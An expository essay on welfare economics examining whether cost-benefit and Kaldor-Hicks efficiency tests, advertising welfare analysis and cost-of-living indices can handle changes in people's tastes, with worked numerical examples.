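# Whether economic efficiency tests can register changes in people's preferences

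## What efficiency tests measure, and why they need fixed tastes

Welfare economics is the study of whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people who live in it. Welfare economists mostly judge this by people's own preferences. If a woman prefers her town with a tram to the same town without one, they count the tram as a gain to her and do not ask whether she ought to like trams. Governments and courts appraise roads, taxes, mergers and pollution rules with efficiency tests based on this standard, the most familiar of which is cost-benefit analysis.

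All of these tests assume that a person's ranking of the options is settled before the analysis begins. The assumption is fair for a bridge toll but much less so for advertising, schooling or a video feed that adapts to keep people watching, because these help form the rankings an economist would then use to judge them. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the policy, institution or technology being evaluated. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics that affects its explanations as much as its advice.

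### The tests and the sums behind them

A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers the new state and nobody prefers the old one. A situation is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible. Hardly anyone objects to Pareto improvements, but real policies rarely qualify. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, point out that the criterion cannot be used to evaluate any policy with a loser, which makes it useless for deciding lawsuits, since an American court can hear a case only if there is an injured party.

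In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way round this. A change passes the Kaldor test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Under the test now named after Hicks, a change passes if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to forgo it. Neither test requires anyone to pay. The economist Allan Feldman's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, stresses that the transfers are a theoretical possibility, and that Kaldor left the question of actually compensating the landlords to politics. The results can be strange. Lozada (2021), in *The Uselessness of Cost-Benefit/Kaldor-Hicks Evaluations in a General Framework*, a rough working draft, notes that a theft passes if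 the thief is rich enough to have paid the owner's price, but fails if the thief is poor.

To apply the tests an analyst needs sums of money, and there are two ways to get them. The compensating variation is the amount that, taken from a person after the change, would put her back where she was before it. The equivalent variation is the amount that, given to her in place of the change, would make her as well off as the change would. (For someone the change harms, both amounts are negative.) Lozada writes them as follows:

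v(p′, i′ − CV) = v(p₀, i₀)

v(p₀, i₀ + EV) = v(p′, i′)

v is the highest place a person can reach on her own ranking with income i at prices p. The subscript 0 marks the old situation and the prime marks the new one.

For a winner, the compensating variation is her willingness to pay, the most she would give up to get the change, and the equivalent variation is her willingness to accept, the least she would take to go without it. For a loser, the compensating variation is her willingness to accept, the least she would take to put up with the change, and the equivalent variation is her willingness to pay to stop it. The Kaldor test therefore compares the winners' willingness to pay with the losers' willingness to accept, while the Hicks test compares the winners' willingness to accept with the losers' willingness to pay. A person's willingness to pay and willingness to accept often differ,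 and the difference matters a good deal in disputes over environmental rights.

The same function v appears on both sides of those equations. If the change alters the person's tastes, she has one function beforehand and another afterwards, and the first equation would set a level of the later function equal to a level of the earlier one. That comparison has no meaning, because in modern theory the numbers only show how she ranks her options. An analyst could double every value of the later function without changing any of the person's choices, but would get a different compensating variation. The analyst therefore has to choose one function as the baseline and use it on both sides, and the test provides no basis for that choice.

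The other definitions also fail to specify whose tastes count, the old or the new, so "nobody prefers the old state" has no definite meaning until someone says which tastes to use. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics holds that, under idealised conditions such as complete and competitive markets, a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The second holds that, with suitably well-behaved preferences and technologies, markets can produce any Pareto-efficient outcome once the government has made the right lump-sum transfers. In both theorems, the economist judges the outcome by the same preferences that drive people's trades. Much the same is true of willingness to pay as a guide to public spending, which *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* describes as a way to simulate voluntary transactions. To simulate a transaction, the economist has to assume that each person has one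 set of tastes at the time of the trade.

Economists use individuals' preferences to measure how well an economic system performs. If the system influences those preferences, the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) argues in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, they are like someone measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He thinks this is why other economists have held so firmly to the assumption of fixed preferences. They wanted a standard based on individuals alone, with no official view about which goods are worth having, and saw no way to keep it if preferences could change.

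He thinks the rod could still be useful if you knew how it stretched, because you could correct for the stretching. He goes on to prove that a consistent ranking survives when habit changes tastes in a particular way. But the analogy hides a difficulty. A surveyor can correct a steel tape for a hot day because the metre is defined independently of the tape. An economist who takes people's preferences as the only standard has nothing independent to check them against, so she must base any correction on the preferences themselves or on some added assumption about them.

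### What counts as a change of taste

The kind of preference change that causes trouble for efficiency tests is a change in how a person ranks the same options under the same information, and it must persist after any immediate prompt is gone. Suppose Ann objects to a new service in January but is willing to pay for it in June. Her tastes may not have changed. The fee may have fallen, her salary may have risen, or she may have learned that the provider doesn't sell its customers' addresses, as she had believed. The June form may also have come with the box already ticked.

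Economists have good reason to be strict about holding tastes fixed, because a change of taste can "explain" any behaviour after the fact. For this reason, George Stigler and Gary Becker laid down a rule in a 1977 paper. As AIER's *What preferences do you want?* summarises it, economists should look first for changes in prices, incomes and constraints, and turn to changed preferences only as a last resort. On von Weizsäcker's reading, Stigler and Becker went further and assumed that everybody has, and always has had, the same preferences.

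This distinction also determines what an analyst should do next. The tests were built for changes in prices and incomes, which leave Ann's ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the equations above apply. With new information there is still only one ranking, about which Ann was at first mistaken, and her later valuation is better informed. If Ann changes her answer as soon as somebody unticks a pre-ticked box, the analyst has a measurement problem, with two answers and no evidence that anything about Ann has changed. She may also have no settled ranking to measure, which is a separate problem. Only when her tastes themselves have changed does the analyst face two rankings that are equally hers and equally well informed.

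In practice, people who live with a service usually learn what it is like and get used to it at the same time, and it is impossible to tell from purchases alone how much of each has happened. In the example below, we assume that tastes change.

### Ann's service, and Ben's

A firm proposes a new service that will come with Ann's flat whether she wants it or not. Under her initial tastes, before the service arrives, she would pay $30 a month to avoid it. Under her later tastes, after she has lived with it, it is worth $20 a month to her. The firm gains $10 a month under either set of tastes. We also assume that what Ann would pay does not depend on how rich she is and that no other prices change, so her willingness to pay equals her willingness to accept, and the Kaldor and Hicks tests cannot disagree.

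Under the initial tastes, introducing the service costs Ann $30 and earns the firm $10, a net loss of $20. The service fails both tests because the firm could not compensate Ann out of its $10 gain, and Ann could offer the firm $15 to drop the plan, which would leave both better off.

The firm introduces it anyway. A year later, somebody proposes removing it. Ann would now lose $20 and the firm $10, and nobody would gain, so removal means a net loss of $30 and also fails the test. Judged by Ann's new tastes, the original introduction was a Pareto improvement, with no compensation needed. The test therefore favors whichever state is already in place. Von Weizsäcker describes the same situation with two baskets of goods, A and B, where a person used to A prefers A and a person used to B prefers B. He asks whether economists should then advise everyone to stay put, and thinks this would be out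 of keeping with a discipline that has always proposed reforms. A more practical objection is that whoever acts first would determine the test's result.

The reverse can also happen. Ben, who lives in the flat below, looks forward to the service and values it at $20. After a year of it, he would pay $30 to be rid of it.

| | Worth of the service, initial tastes | Worth of the service, later tastes | Net result of introducing it, initial tastes | Net result of removing it, later tastes |
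|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −$30 | +$20 | −$20 | −$30 |
| Ben | +$20 | −$30 | +$30 | +$20 |

Both moves pass the test for Ben, although neither does for Ann. If his old tastes return once the service is gone, the firm can restore it, then withdraw it again, and so on, passing the test each time. The approved gains would add up to $50 per cycle, even though each cycle leaves Ben and the firm exactly where they started.

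Ben's case is probably the more dangerous one for everyday practice, because analysts generally have to rely on valuations collected beforehand, and his looks excellent at that point. For such cases, von Weizsäcker proposes checking whether a new bridge that was worth building by the preferences people had before it existed is still worth it by the preferences they have afterwards. If using the bridge makes people want it more, the demand curve shifts outwards and the approval stands. If using it makes them want it less, the approval may not hold. He considers this second possibility irrelevant to the real world. That is a strong claim, and people's experience of trying to give up habits may be a reason to question it.

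As he acknowledges, the check covers only approved projects, because nobody can observe the tastes that people would have acquired from a project that never went ahead. It therefore can't be applied to Ann's service, which was rejected in advance. He does discuss similar cases in markets, where entrepreneurs launch products that most people would have voted down and people come to like them. He counts the result as an improvement. It may be, but the approval comes from tastes that the product itself produced. If later approval is enough to vindicate Ann's service, then later regret should be enough to condemn Ben's.

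### The Scitovsky reversal is a different problem

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that the Kaldor test can approve a change and then approve its reversal. Ben's loop resembles this flaw only superficially, as a small example with unchanging tastes shows.

Adam and Eve consume bread and wine. Adam will always give up two bottles for a loaf, and Eve will always give up two loaves for a bottle. So we can score Adam's position as twice his loaves plus his bottles, and Eve's as her loaves plus twice her bottles. At the start there are 12 loaves and 6 bottles. Adam has 3 of the loaves and Eve has everything else, so Adam scores 6 and Eve scores 21. A reform then shifts production towards wine, so that there are 6 loaves and 12 bottles, and redistributes the goods so that Eve has 3 of the bottles and Adam has everything else. Adam now scores 21 and Eve scores 6.

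The reform passes the test because Adam could compensate Eve. If he gave her 3 loaves and 8 bottles, his score would be 7 and hers 25, and both would be better off than before the reform. Going back also passes. Eve would gain, and she could give Adam 8 of her 9 loaves and 3 of her 6 bottles. Her score would then be 7 and his 25, so both would be better off than they were after the reform.

The problem comes from how goods are distributed, since nobody's tastes have changed. The bread-heavy economy could do most for Adam, who loves bread, but in that economy Eve owns nearly everything, and the wine-heavy economy has the opposite mismatch. Each economy therefore looks worse than the other would if the other's goods were redistributed. Scitovsky's remedy was to pass a change only if it meets Kaldor's condition and its reversal does not. Money measures have a similar flaw. In 1974 Robin Boadway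 showed that the sum of compensating variations can be positive both for a move and for the move back. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law reports later work which found that this is the rule when relative prices change and people substitute one good for another.

The same entry lists conditions under which the problem disappears. One is that relative prices stay the same, which is the standard assumption in cost-benefit studies and is built into the example of Ann and Ben. Scitovsky's remedy, the two-edged test, then gives a clear answer for each set of Ann's tastes. By her initial tastes, introducing the service fails and removing it would pass, so the test rejects the service. By her later tastes, the test clearly favours it. The conflict remains because it is between the two sets of tastes, not within either one.

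### Three things "register" can mean

Whether an efficiency test can register a change in preferences depends on what "register" means. In the weakest sense, it means detecting that tastes have changed. An analyst who surveys Ann only once cannot detect this. If the analyst surveys her again a year later, he will find that Ann's figure has gone from −$30 to +$20, but the same $50 swing would appear if Ann had merely learned something or answered a differently worded question. Evidence of a change in taste has to come from outside the test, for instance from an experiment that holds prices and information constant.

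In a more demanding sense, a test registers a change in tastes if it can still rank the two states. For Ann and Ben, it cannot do so until someone chooses a baseline. But a shift in tastes prevents a ranking only when it is large enough to change the sign of the total. If the service had been worth $5 to Ann at first and $20 later, both sets of tastes would have favoured it, and only the size of the net gain, $15 or $30 a month, would have been in doubt.

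In the most demanding sense, a test registers a change in tastes only if it gives the change itself a value, good or bad. The arithmetic above doesn't do this. The −$20 and the +$30 are values of the service, each measured by one set of tastes, and neither includes a value for Ann's change from disliking the service to liking it. Counting the $50 difference as a benefit would also be wrong, because it would compare amounts that come from two different rankings. Yet people often care about this kind of change, and some policies exist to bring it about. Kniess, in *Shaping people's preferences*, discusses tobacco policies whose fundamental aim is to discourage and prevent the preference for smoking itself. A cost-benefit study can count the illness that such a policy averts and the enjoyment that smokers give up, but it has no separate entry for the loss of the wish to smoke, which was the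 policy's aim.

An analyst could try to value a change in tastes by using meta-preferences, or preferences over preferences, which Gary Becker and Amartya Sen both wrote about. The usual example is a smoker who would pay to stop wanting cigarettes. Similarly, the analyst could ask what Ann would pay to become, or to avoid becoming, a person who likes the service. Von Weizsäcker objects that the theory would still have to assume fixed preferences, only at a higher level. His logic is right, but whether the objection matters depends on the case. A smoker's wish to be free of smoking may well be steadier than the craving, while a year with the service might change Ann's view of what sort of person to be along with her tastes.

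### The limits of preference sovereignty

Efficiency tests rest on a moral commitment that the economist Tyler Cowen (1993), in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty*, calls preference sovereignty. This is the norm that people's tastes are the source of information about their welfare and that policies should be judged by how far they satisfy those tastes. Cowen treats standard welfare economics as the analytical form of this norm. In it, the best outcome is the one that exhausts all the gains from trade. What counts as a gain from trade depends on a starting distribution of wealth and a fixed ordering of preferences, both of which the analyst takes as given.

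The norm therefore fails when Ann's tastes change. If the January Ann and the June Ann disagree, calling Ann sovereign does not settle which of them to follow, and siding with either requires a judgement that sovereignty was supposed to make unnecessary. Cowen has since made the broader point in his book *Stubborn Attachments*. He writes that "what we want" does not suffice to define the good, and that we must often judge preferences by other values, including justice and beauty. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in Overcoming Bias' *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, but he disagrees and defends the usual focus on preferences. As his title suggests, he would count people's moral choices as part of the evidence about what they prefer. This partly answers the charge that preferences leave out justice, but it helps much less with Ann's case, because her moral preferences could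 change as easily as her taste in services.

Cowen acknowledges that the alternatives to the Paretian framework are no better. He called them "seriously incomplete" in an essay from the early 1990s, whose introduction he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What a non-Paretian welfare economics would have to look like* (2014). He also asked whether they could avoid collapsing back into the Paretian framework, and warned readers not to expect a definitive answer.

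Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, take a more modest view, treating preferences as evidence of welfare. They deny that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, since people sometimes want things for other people's sake and sometimes want what is bad for them because they have their facts wrong. On this view, an economist may ask which of Ann's two valuations is better evidence of what is good for her, but answering requires some independent idea of what that is. Asking people how happy they are may not provide one. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) explains that if institutions also shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives, then the standard behind their reported happiness changes too.

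## Advertising judged by tastes before and after

Ann's service changed her tastes as a side effect, but advertisers often try to change tastes. *Advertising and Welfare*, a textbook chapter by Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), puts their spending at about 2% of GDP a year. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that creating desires was the central function of modern advertising. If he was right, a firm can pay to create a desire and charge people for satisfying it, and a cost-benefit analysis can still count the firm as a source of gains.

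Dixit and Norman (1978), in a paper also called *Advertising and Welfare*, applied conventional welfare economics to advertising of this kind. They concluded that firms advertise too much, even if the economist judges by people's tastes after the advertising and counts the firm's extra profit as a benefit to society. The result is surprising because, by those tastes, people are glad to have the product, and the firm is richer. The explanation is advertising's effect on the price.

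### Why the last advertisement does harm

Suppose a monopolist runs an amount of advertising a and sells x units at price p. Let t stand for a fixed taste, labelled by the amount of advertising that produces it, so that t = 0 is the initial taste. P(x; t) is the most that buyers with taste t would pay for the xth unit. Surplus at that taste is the area under its demand curve, up to the quantity the firm actually sells, less the cost of production C and the cost of advertising K:

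W(a; t) = ∫₀ˣ P(z; t) dz − C(x) − K(a)

What buyers pay the firm does not appear, because it is a loss to them and an equal gain to the firm. When the firm advertises a little more, x changes but t does not:

dW/da = P(x; t)·dx/da − C′·dx/da − K′

The firm's profit is Π = px − C(x) − K(a), and it changes by

dΠ/da = p·dx/da + x·dp/da − C′·dx/da − K′

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the equation at the centre of the argument, which Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, sets out in much the same form:

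dW/da = dΠ/da − x·dp/da + [P(x; t) − p]·dx/da

Now judge by the tastes that prevail at the firm's chosen level of advertising. Buyers with those tastes purchase until the last unit is worth exactly its price, so P(x; t) = p and the final term vanishes. The firm has also pushed its advertising to the point where a little more adds nothing to profit, so dΠ/da = 0. That leaves

dW/da = −x·dp/da

A little more advertising therefore reduces surplus by the quantity sold times the rise in price. If advertising raises the price, the firm advertises too much. It counts the higher price on every unit as part of the return on its campaign, but most of those units would have sold anyway, and on them the higher price only moves money from buyers to the firm. The firm is spending real resources partly to obtain that transfer.

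The case is stronger when judged by initial tastes. The final term is no longer zero, because P(x; 0) is below p: without the advertising, buyers would not have thought the last unit worth its price. If advertising increases sales, this term adds a second loss. The same equation applies to a firm that is just starting to advertise. If the price rises, the gain in surplus is smaller than the gain in profit, so profitability is necessary but not sufficient for a small campaign to be worthwhile.

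Dixit and Norman find that the excess is even larger when several firms compete. Each firm advertises partly to take customers from the others, so together they advertise more than would maximise their joint profit, and dΠ/da for the industry is negative. Schmalensee accepts this for a fixed number of firms. He is less sure of their result for monopolistic competition, where firms can enter freely, and suspects that it depends on the particular demand functions.

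### A campaign in numbers

Suppose a firm can make its product at no cost and faces the demand curve p = 12 − x. Each advertisement raises what buyers would pay for every unit by $1, so after *a* advertisements the curve is p = 12 + *a* − x. Each advertisement costs more than the last because good slots run out, and *a* advertisements cost *a*² dollars in total. The firm always charges the most profitable price, (12 + *a*)/2 dollars, and sells (12 + *a*)/2 units. Its profit is (12 + *a*)²/4 − *a*², which is highest at four advertisements. In the table, "later tastes" are buyers' tastes after those four advertisements.

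| Advertisements | Price ($) | Units sold | Profit ($) | Surplus, initial tastes ($) | Surplus, later tastes ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 41.3 | 55.9 | 81.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 47.3 | 52.9 | 82.9 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 80.0 |

At four advertisements, the firm sells 8 units and the price is rising by 50 cents per advertisement. According to the formula, surplus judged by later tastes is falling at $4 per advertisement. Judged by initial tastes, it is falling at $6, because the last unit sells for $8 but is worth only $4 to someone who never saw the campaign. A regulator who cut the firm back from four advertisements to two would raise surplus by either standard.

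A regulator would find it harder to justify banning the campaign altogether, because the ban is a gain of $6 by initial tastes but a loss of $2 by later tastes. Dixit and Norman's result that advertising is excessive concerns the last bit of advertising, so it does not imply that a campaign is worse than none. Even by initial tastes, the first advertisement does some good here, because the monopolist was selling too little and the advertisement leads people to buy more of something that costs nothing to make.

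So the test can sometimes give an answer without a choice of baseline, but only when advertising raises the price. If advertising increases the number sold by the same proportion at every price, and each unit costs the same to make, a monopolist has no reason to change its price. The last advertisement is then harmless by prevailing tastes but harmful by initial ones. Schmalensee points out that the argument for excess becomes circular in this case, because it assumes that advertising inflates demand beyond what true tastes would justify. If true tastes were instead the ones people would have after unlimited advertising, the same algebra would show that the monopolist advertises too little.

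Advertising's effect on prices varies by market. Tremblay and Tremblay report that in 1972 Lee Benham found eyeglasses selling for $37.48 in American states that banned advertising for them and $17.98 in states that allowed it. But much of this advertising tells people where glasses are cheap, which changes their information rather than their tastes. For beer and cigarettes, where image matters more, the studies Tremblay and Tremblay review suggest that a small increase in advertising raises prices. Both findings can be true of the same market, since a ban may stop firms from competing on price, while extra spending on image, where advertising is allowed, may push prices up.

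Shapiro (1980), in a comment on the paper, found a gap in the argument from later tastes, which treats all buyers as one. Suppose each unit costs $8 to make, and Carl would pay $11 for one while Dina would pay $9. The firm earns most by charging $11 and selling only to Carl. An advertisement then raises the amount Dina would pay to $15 but doesn't change Carl's, so the firm charges $15 and sells only to Dina. The firm sells one unit both times, and a calculation from the total demand curve after the advertisement would value that unit at $15 both times and show no gain. But the unit Carl bought before the advertisement was worth only $11 to him. By later tastes, the advertisement has moved the unit to someone who values it $4 more, so if the advertisement cost less than $4, surplus has risen along with the price. By initial tastes, the same move loses $2. Shapiro's point therefore weakens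 the more surprising of Dixit and Norman's two results, the one that uses later tastes, but doesn't affect the other.

### The gain that both standards leave out

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in another comment on the paper, raised the more basic objection that holding tastes fixed, whether in their initial or later state, leaves out any benefit from the change itself. The owner of an advertised watch, for example, may enjoy a prestige that the same watch lacked before. They would compare people's position without the campaign, judged by their original tastes, with their position under the campaign, judged by their new ones.

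In the example, this means comparing the $80 of surplus with the campaign, judged by later tastes, to the $54 without it, judged by initial tastes. The campaign now produces a gain of $26, whereas the fixed standards gave a loss of $6 and a gain of $2. Nearly all of the $26 comes from the 6 units that people were already buying, each of which is now worth $4 more to them. The last advertisement adds $1 of value to each of the 8 units, and counting that $8 turns the fall of $4 into a rise of $4, so by this standard the firm advertises too little rather than too much.

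Dixit and Norman (1979) defended their paper in a reply, arguing, as Schmalensee reports it, that advertising might well raise the subjective value of the same goods but that it is improper to count such effects. Caution is reasonable because the $80 and the $54 come from two different rankings. A demand curve shows what 8 units are worth to a person compared with having none, but not whether having none feels the same after the campaign as it did before. The $26 figure is correct only if someone who buys nothing is exactly as content with the advertisements around as without them, which is not true of someone whose old coat now looks shabby to him.

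Dixit and Norman's approach also has a drawback. If prestige is a real pleasure, leaving it out means deciding to value it at zero, and economists doing efficiency analysis aren't usually entitled to decide which pleasures count.

### Stable tastes underneath

Another response is to deny that tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker (1977) do this in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where their rule is to look for explanations in prices and incomes first. They concede that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and ask readers to judge the idea by how much it explains.

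On their account, people want basic things such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, and want market goods only because they can combine them with time and skill to produce these things at home. Someone who listens to a lot of music comes to want more of it even though his taste for enjoyment hasn't changed, because practice has made him better at listening and he now gets more enjoyment from each hour.

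Advertising works in a similar way. A household that buys x units of a good gets Z = g·x units of what it really wants, and advertising raises g. The household's true price for a unit of Z, which Stigler and Becker call a shadow price, is the shop price divided by g. Suppose a $100 jacket yields one unit of prestige, and a campaign raises that to 1.25 units. The price of a unit of prestige falls from $100 to $80, and people buy more jackets, just as they would buy more bread if bread got cheaper. The campaign shifts the demand curve for jackets without shifting the demand curve for prestige.

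This would bring advertising back within the efficiency tests, which handle price changes well. But Stigler and Becker let g depend on knowledge "whether real or fancied", so the household buys more if it believes, correctly or not, that the jacket yields more. If a vitamin pill does nothing, the fall in the shadow price is imaginary, and a test that counted it would record a benefit nobody received. Prestige is harder to classify because a jacket is prestigious if everyone believes it is.

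Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, took a simpler route to the same end. They treat an advertisement as a good in its own right that complements the product, as butter complements bread. A person who has butter will pay more for bread, and nobody concludes that butter has changed his tastes. They put advertisements and products together in one stable "metautility" function, so the equation for the compensating variation again has the same function on both sides:

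v(p′, i′ − CV, a′) = v(p₀, i₀, a₀)

This formally restores the test, because a single ranking covers life with and without the campaign and the analyst has no baseline to choose. Becker and Murphy do not conclude that advertising is good. In their theory, an advertisement can be a bad, and whether a market supplies too much or too little advertising depends on several variables.

The example shows how much that leaves open. A stable function that produces exactly the demand curves above is

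u = (12 + a)x − x²/2 + h(a) + money left over

where h(a) is whatever the advertisements do to a person regardless of what he buys. Since h(a) does not depend on x, it has no effect on how much of the product he buys, and sales data cannot reveal it. If h is zero, the campaign is worth $26, as Fisher and McGowan would have it. If four advertisements leave people $24 worse off in annoyance or envy, it is worth $2, which is what the later tastes said. If they leave people $32 worse off, the answer is a loss of $6, the same as by initial tastes. Becker and Murphy have replaced a choice between baselines with an unknown quantity. That is progress, because one can at least try to measure a quantity.

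In *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, the economist John Quiggin (2006) grants that shoes which make you feel like a basketball star are better than shoes which merely cover your feet. But he notes that advertisements that make you discontented with what you already own, or that spoil your view of a rival's product, are complements too, and sell just as well. He credits Becker and Murphy with a neat way to tell whether an advertisement is a good or a bad, by whether people will pay for it or must be paid or forced to take it in. By that standard, he thinks most of what we call advertising is a bad.

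### Telling a complement from a changed taste

Advertising that makes people value a brand's cola more could have informed them, given the drink an image they enjoy, or changed what they like. Tremblay and Tremblay describe a test by Daniel Ackerberg that separates the first possibility from the other two. He compared how advertisements for a new yogurt, Yoplait 150, affected households that had already bought it and households that had not. Information about a yogurt is of little use to someone who has eaten it, but image and persuasion should affect both groups. The advertisements raised demand only among households that had never bought the yogurt, so in this case they seem mainly to have informed people.

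Separating image from persuasion is much harder. In blind tastings most drinkers cannot tell one ordinary American beer from another, yet they favour a beer when they can see its label. Tremblay and Tremblay note that this fits both accounts. Becker and Murphy cite as support a finding, described by The Marketing Society, that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after they have bought it. If the advertisement complements the car, owning the car should make the advertisement more enjoyable. But buyers who wanted reassurance about an expensive decision would behave the same way.

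Viewers' choices offer another kind of evidence. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* points out that people partly control their exposure to advertisements, since they can change channel, click away from an online video advertisement or throw out a leaflet unread. If advertisements complement the products they promote, heavy users of a product should skip fewer of its advertisements. This pattern would show that some viewers like the advertisements, but not that their tastes had stayed the same, because people whose tastes had changed might enjoy them too.

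A more direct test would ask people, before an advertising campaign and again after it, whether they would rather have both the advertisements and the product at its new price, or neither. Someone with one stable ranking that covers both should give the same answer each time, provided that he knew beforehand what the campaign would be like. If he refuses before the campaign and accepts after it, either he was misinformed at first or his ranking has changed. Observing what happens when a campaign stops is less decisive. If people soon value the product less, that suggests the advertisements were a complement to it, but if they continue to value it as much, they may have acquired a new taste or may still remember the advertised image.

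The estimated value of advertising can change by billions of dollars depending on how advertising is assumed to affect consumers. In 2001 Farr and colleagues estimated the effect of lifting restrictions on American cigarette advertising, and Tremblay and Tremblay reproduce their figures. Every version of the estimate included $630 million in benefits from the broadcasting that advertising would pay for, $1,460 million in health costs, and $1,920 million in profits lost because prices would fall. The consumers' gain was $2,490 million if advertising is pure persuasion, $2,920 million if it is information, and $7,710 million if it creates an image that smokers enjoy. In total, lifting the restrictions would lose about $250 million on the first view, gain $170 million on the second, and gain almost $5 billion on the third.

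Tremblay and Tremblay suggest weighting the estimates 70% for persuasion and 30% for information, which makes the restrictions efficient by a small margin. They take the 70% from surveys in which about that share of consumers said that advertising persuades people to buy things they don't want, so they are using a share of respondents as a share of advertising. If they had put 95% on persuasion and 5% on image, the total would have slightly favoured lifting the restrictions.

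## Real income and diets when tastes have moved

Tastes also drift without anybody trying to change them, while prices and incomes are changing too. An economist who wants to know whether people are better off than they were twenty years ago has to allow for all these changes, and the usual tool is a cost-of-living index. It is the factor by which a person's spending would have to be multiplied after prices change to leave her as well off as before. If the index is 1.10 and her income has risen by 15%, she is better off. Dividing her income by the index gives her real income.

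Let C(p, u; t) be the least that a person with tastes t must spend, at prices p, to reach level u on her own ranking. The index is

C(p′, u; t) / C(p₀, u; t)

with the old prices below the line and the new ones above it. The same t appears in both places, for the same reason that the compensating variation needs one function v.

### Today's tastes at yesterday's prices

Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell argued in a 1968 essay that an economist cannot find out whether a person gets more satisfaction from her present income with her present tastes than she once got from her old income with her old tastes. Nobody ever chooses between the two, so economists cannot infer the answer from what people buy. Martin (2020), in *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement*, reports their view that any such comparison puts arbitrary weights on satisfaction at different dates. But an economist can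 ask how much income a person with today's tastes would have needed at the old prices to be as well off as she is now, because this compares both budgets using the same preferences.

He could equally well use yesterday's tastes. Fisher and Shell preferred today's because they thought every practical question about the cost of living is "answered with reference to current, not base-year tastes". A government that adjusts pensions for inflation, for example, is trying to look after the pensioners it has now. This reason is good when tastes have changed on their own, but much weaker when the policy under review has changed them, as Ann's service changed hers.

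The choice can make a large difference. Suppose Grace spends $100 a week on beef and chicken, and has what economists call Cobb-Douglas preferences, which means that she spends a fixed share of her budget on each good whatever the prices are. The shares measure her tastes. She starts by spending half on each. Then the price of beef doubles, the price of chicken halves, and her tastes shift so that she spends 20% on beef and 80% on chicken. If s is the share for beef, her index is

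2^s × (1/2)^(1−s)

With s = 0.5 it is 1.00, so by her initial tastes the two price changes cancel out. With s = 0.2 it is about 0.66, so by her later tastes she could live as well on $66 now as she would have on $100 at the old prices. Her $100 is now worth what $152 would have been worth then. If a trade deal had caused the price changes, a test using her initial tastes would show no benefit to Grace, and the deal would fail if it cost her even a dollar. A test using her later tastes would show that she was better off even if the deal cost her a third of her income.

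All of this assumes that Grace's tastes changed. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a person switches between goods, as the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities she buys when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, it is always 1. If Grace's elasticity is 2, the price changes alone would move her from 50/50 to 20/80, so her tastes have not changed and the index is 0.80. The same receipts are therefore consistent with an index of 1.00, 0.66 or 0.80, and only an independent estimate of the elasticity can show whether her tastes changed and a baseline has to be chosen.

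### What a chained index records

Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, apply Fisher and Shell's approach to whole economies. They measure the change in welfare by the equivalent variation at later tastes, written as a proportional change φ (in logarithms) in initial income:

v(p′, i′; t′) = v(p₀, e^φ · i₀; t′)

Here t′ stands for later tastes, and e^φ is 1.52 for Grace. They choose the equivalent variation because it converts every outcome into dollars at one set of prices, so unlike the compensating variation, it can rank any number of outcomes consistently. In a companion paper they use the compensation principle to extend the measure to people with different tastes, asking how much an economy's initial resources would have to change so that everyone could be made indifferent between the two situations.

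Statistical agencies instead measure real consumption and GDP with chained indices, which weight each period's price changes by people's spending at the time and multiply the results together. This gives the right answer if tastes are stable and people's spending shares don't depend on how rich they are. When tastes shift, a chained index weights the early price changes by early tastes and the late ones by late tastes. If Grace's prices and tastes change steadily over the same ten years, her chained index ends at 0.81, which in logarithms is exactly halfway between 1.00 and 0.66. Baqaee and Burstein show that, for modest changes, a chained index gives taste-driven switches in spending half the weight that the later-taste measure does. The two measures differ only if tastes shift towards goods whose relative prices are rising or falling.

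A chained index also depends on the order of events. If all of Grace's price changes come before her tastes shift, her index is 1.00, and if they come afterwards it is 0.66. Suppose prices change first, then her tastes shift, then prices return to their old levels, and finally her tastes return too. The index is 1.00 after the first price changes and is multiplied by 1.52 when prices return. It therefore shows a 52% rise in Grace's cost of living, even though her prices and tastes are back where they started.

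After the event, economists can calculate the later-taste measure from the price changes, the final spending shares and the elasticities of substitution. They don't need separate information on how tastes changed, because the final shares already reflect it. Before the event, they have to predict those shares, which requires knowing fully how tastes will change. The initial-taste measure needs only today's shares and elasticities. Analysts appraising a policy in advance therefore have a practical reason to use initial tastes, whatever they think about whose tastes ought to count.

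### How large the gap is

The longest-run application in Baqaee and Burstein's January 2022 draft concerns American productivity, the output the economy gets from given inputs. Measured productivity grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. It would have grown by 78% if spending had not shifted towards services, where productivity grew slowly. Baqaee and Burstein calculate what the growth was worth to people if changing tastes and rising incomes explain the whole shift and relative prices explain none of it. It was worth about 46% by the preferences of 2014 and 78% by those of 1947. The 1947 figure is higher because people then cared more about the manufactured goods that later became much easier to make.

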